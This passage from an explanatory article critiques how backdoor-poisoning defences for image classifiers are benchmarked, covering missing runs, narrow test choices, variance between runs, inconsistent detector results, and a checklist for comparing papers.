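The 2024 grid also has gaps, since Wu and colleagues report only 11,492 of the 15,360 attack-defence pairs that its design implies. If the reported total includes runs without a defence, as the 2022 total did, the full grid would have 16,320 runs and 30% of them would be missing.

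Some combinations are impossible because a clean-label attack can't poison more images than the target class contains. This rules out clean-label attacks at poisoning ratios of 5% and 10% on CIFAR-100 and of 1%, 5% and 10% on Tiny ImageNet. If two of the 12 attacks keep the original labels, as SIG and LC did in 2022, this limit accounts for 640 of the 3,868 missing pairs. Most of the missing pairs must have other causes, such as defences that don't work with a particular architecture.

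The 2022 total of 8,000 evaluations matches the full design exactly, even though, according to the supplement, clean-label attacks may not be possible at high poisoning ratios and ANP isn't suitable for the suite's VGG-19. The total therefore seems to count planned combinations rather than completed runs.

Missing results matter most in averages. If a defence has no results for the hardest attacks or the largest networks, its mean covers an easier set of tests than the mean of a defence that has them. A fair comparison of two defences uses only the combinations of attack and network for which both have results.

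### What defence papers test

A suite at least applies its choices consistently, whereas individual papers choose their own tests. Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers and found that these tests tend to be narrow. The papers relied heavily on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and most used three datasets and one to five attacks. BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks, and none of the five most popular was more recent than SIG. The most recent of the popular baseline defences was ABL, from 2021. A few papers did not compare their method with any other defence.

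About 58% of the defence papers considered an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and tries to get around it. The share was 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. Abad and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that such tests are almost never done, which contradicts their own count. The count may still overstate how thoroughly defences were tested, since it includes any paper that considered an adaptive attacker, however weak the attack.

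Only about 5% of the 183 papers reported how long the defence takes to run, and only 9 measured how well the attack was hidden. Around 80% provided source code, so other researchers can often fill in what a paper left out.

Random variation between runs also makes published numbers harder to compare. When Abad and colleagues ran BadNets ten times at a ratio of 0.5%, ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences. If, for example, two defences each have an ASR with a standard deviation of 20 points from run to run, the difference between single runs of the two has a standard deviation of 28 points, so a 30-point lead could easily be luck.

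This experiment covers one attack at the lowest ratio tested, where instability is most likely, so it doesn't show how much ASR varies at 5% or for other triggers. Computing time is an obvious reason why such checks are rare. Repeating the 170 days of main experiments ten times would take well over four years on the same hardware.

Abad and colleagues also acknowledge that they surveyed only nine conferences and no journals, and considered only defences for images. They acknowledge that their selection of about 15 defences from 183 could seem cherry-picked. They chose defences with working public code and preferred ones that were easy to integrate, so their results may not represent methods that are harder to run.

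### One detector, one trigger, three papers

Unicorn's results on BadNets show how these differences add up. According to Yang and colleagues, its inventors reported a detection rate of 95% at a poisoning ratio of 5%. Abad and colleagues, who included Unicorn in their CIFAR-100 tests, found that detectors caught successful BadNets attacks across different networks. Yang and colleagues' own rates range from 12% to 98%:

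| Dataset | Classes the trigger should work on | Poisoning ratio | Poisoned images | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All | 0.1% | 50 | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 | One | 0.1% | 50 | 80% |
| GTSRB | All | 0.1% | 39 | 12% |
| GTSRB | Seven | 3.2% | about 1,250 | 98% |

On GTSRB, the attack meant to be limited to a few classes was easier to detect, although such attacks are usually harder to detect. Its trigger also sent 98.84% of images from the other classes to the target, so it was in effect an ordinary BadNets attack with about 32 times as many poisoned images. That probably explains most of the jump from 12% to 98%. The gap between 54% and 80% on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance, since each figure comes from only ten backdoored models.

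A separate test by Yang and colleagues gives better evidence that the ratio matters, because they varied the ratio while keeping the detector and attack the same. Raising it from 1% to 10% for Bpp, the attack that coarsens an image's colours, increased MMBD's detection rate from 0% to 66%. Raising it from 5% to 10% increased the detection rate from 30% to 78% for LC, but only from 90% to 98% for WaNet. Because the effect differs between attacks, no general correction can convert a result at one ratio into a result at another.

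The definition of success also affects the Unicorn figures, because Yang and colleagues require the detector to name the right target class. By that standard, Unicorn's 54% detection rate is clearly better than chance, even though it also flagged 48% of their clean CIFAR-10 runs. A detector that raised alarms 48% of the time and picked one of the ten classes at random would be right only about 5% of the time. But with so many false alarms, Unicorn would be of little use to someone who doesn't know whether a model is clean. For the same reason, the 95% reported by its inventors means little without the corresponding false alarm rate.

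### What to match before comparing two numbers

A reader can often convert one metric into another, but arithmetic can't correct for a different attack. Before comparing results from two papers, it is worth checking:

- **The trigger.** Its pattern, size, position and blending weight, and whether the code adds it before or after resizing and normalisation.
- **The poisoned images.** How many there are, how many clean images share their label, which classes they come from, and whether the attacker also adds triggered images with correct labels.
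- **The model before the defence.** The dataset and number of classes, the network, the training procedure, who controls it, and the resulting clean accuracy and ASR.
- **The defence.** Its settings, how the researchers chose them and any detection threshold, and how many clean images it had.
- **The score.** What counts as a success, the FPR, and the share of poisoned items in the test.
- **The runs.** How many models and seeds lie behind each number, and what happened to runs that failed.

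Few pairs of papers will match on all of these, and many papers don't report them all. As a shortcut, readers can compare the results for an older defence that both papers tested on the same trigger. Two teams reported nearly the same detection rates for SCAn on CIFAR-10, which makes their other results easier to compare, but two other papers reported very different rates for MMBD on patch triggers. When a shared baseline differs that much, readers can't safely assume that a new method's lead in one paper would hold in the other.
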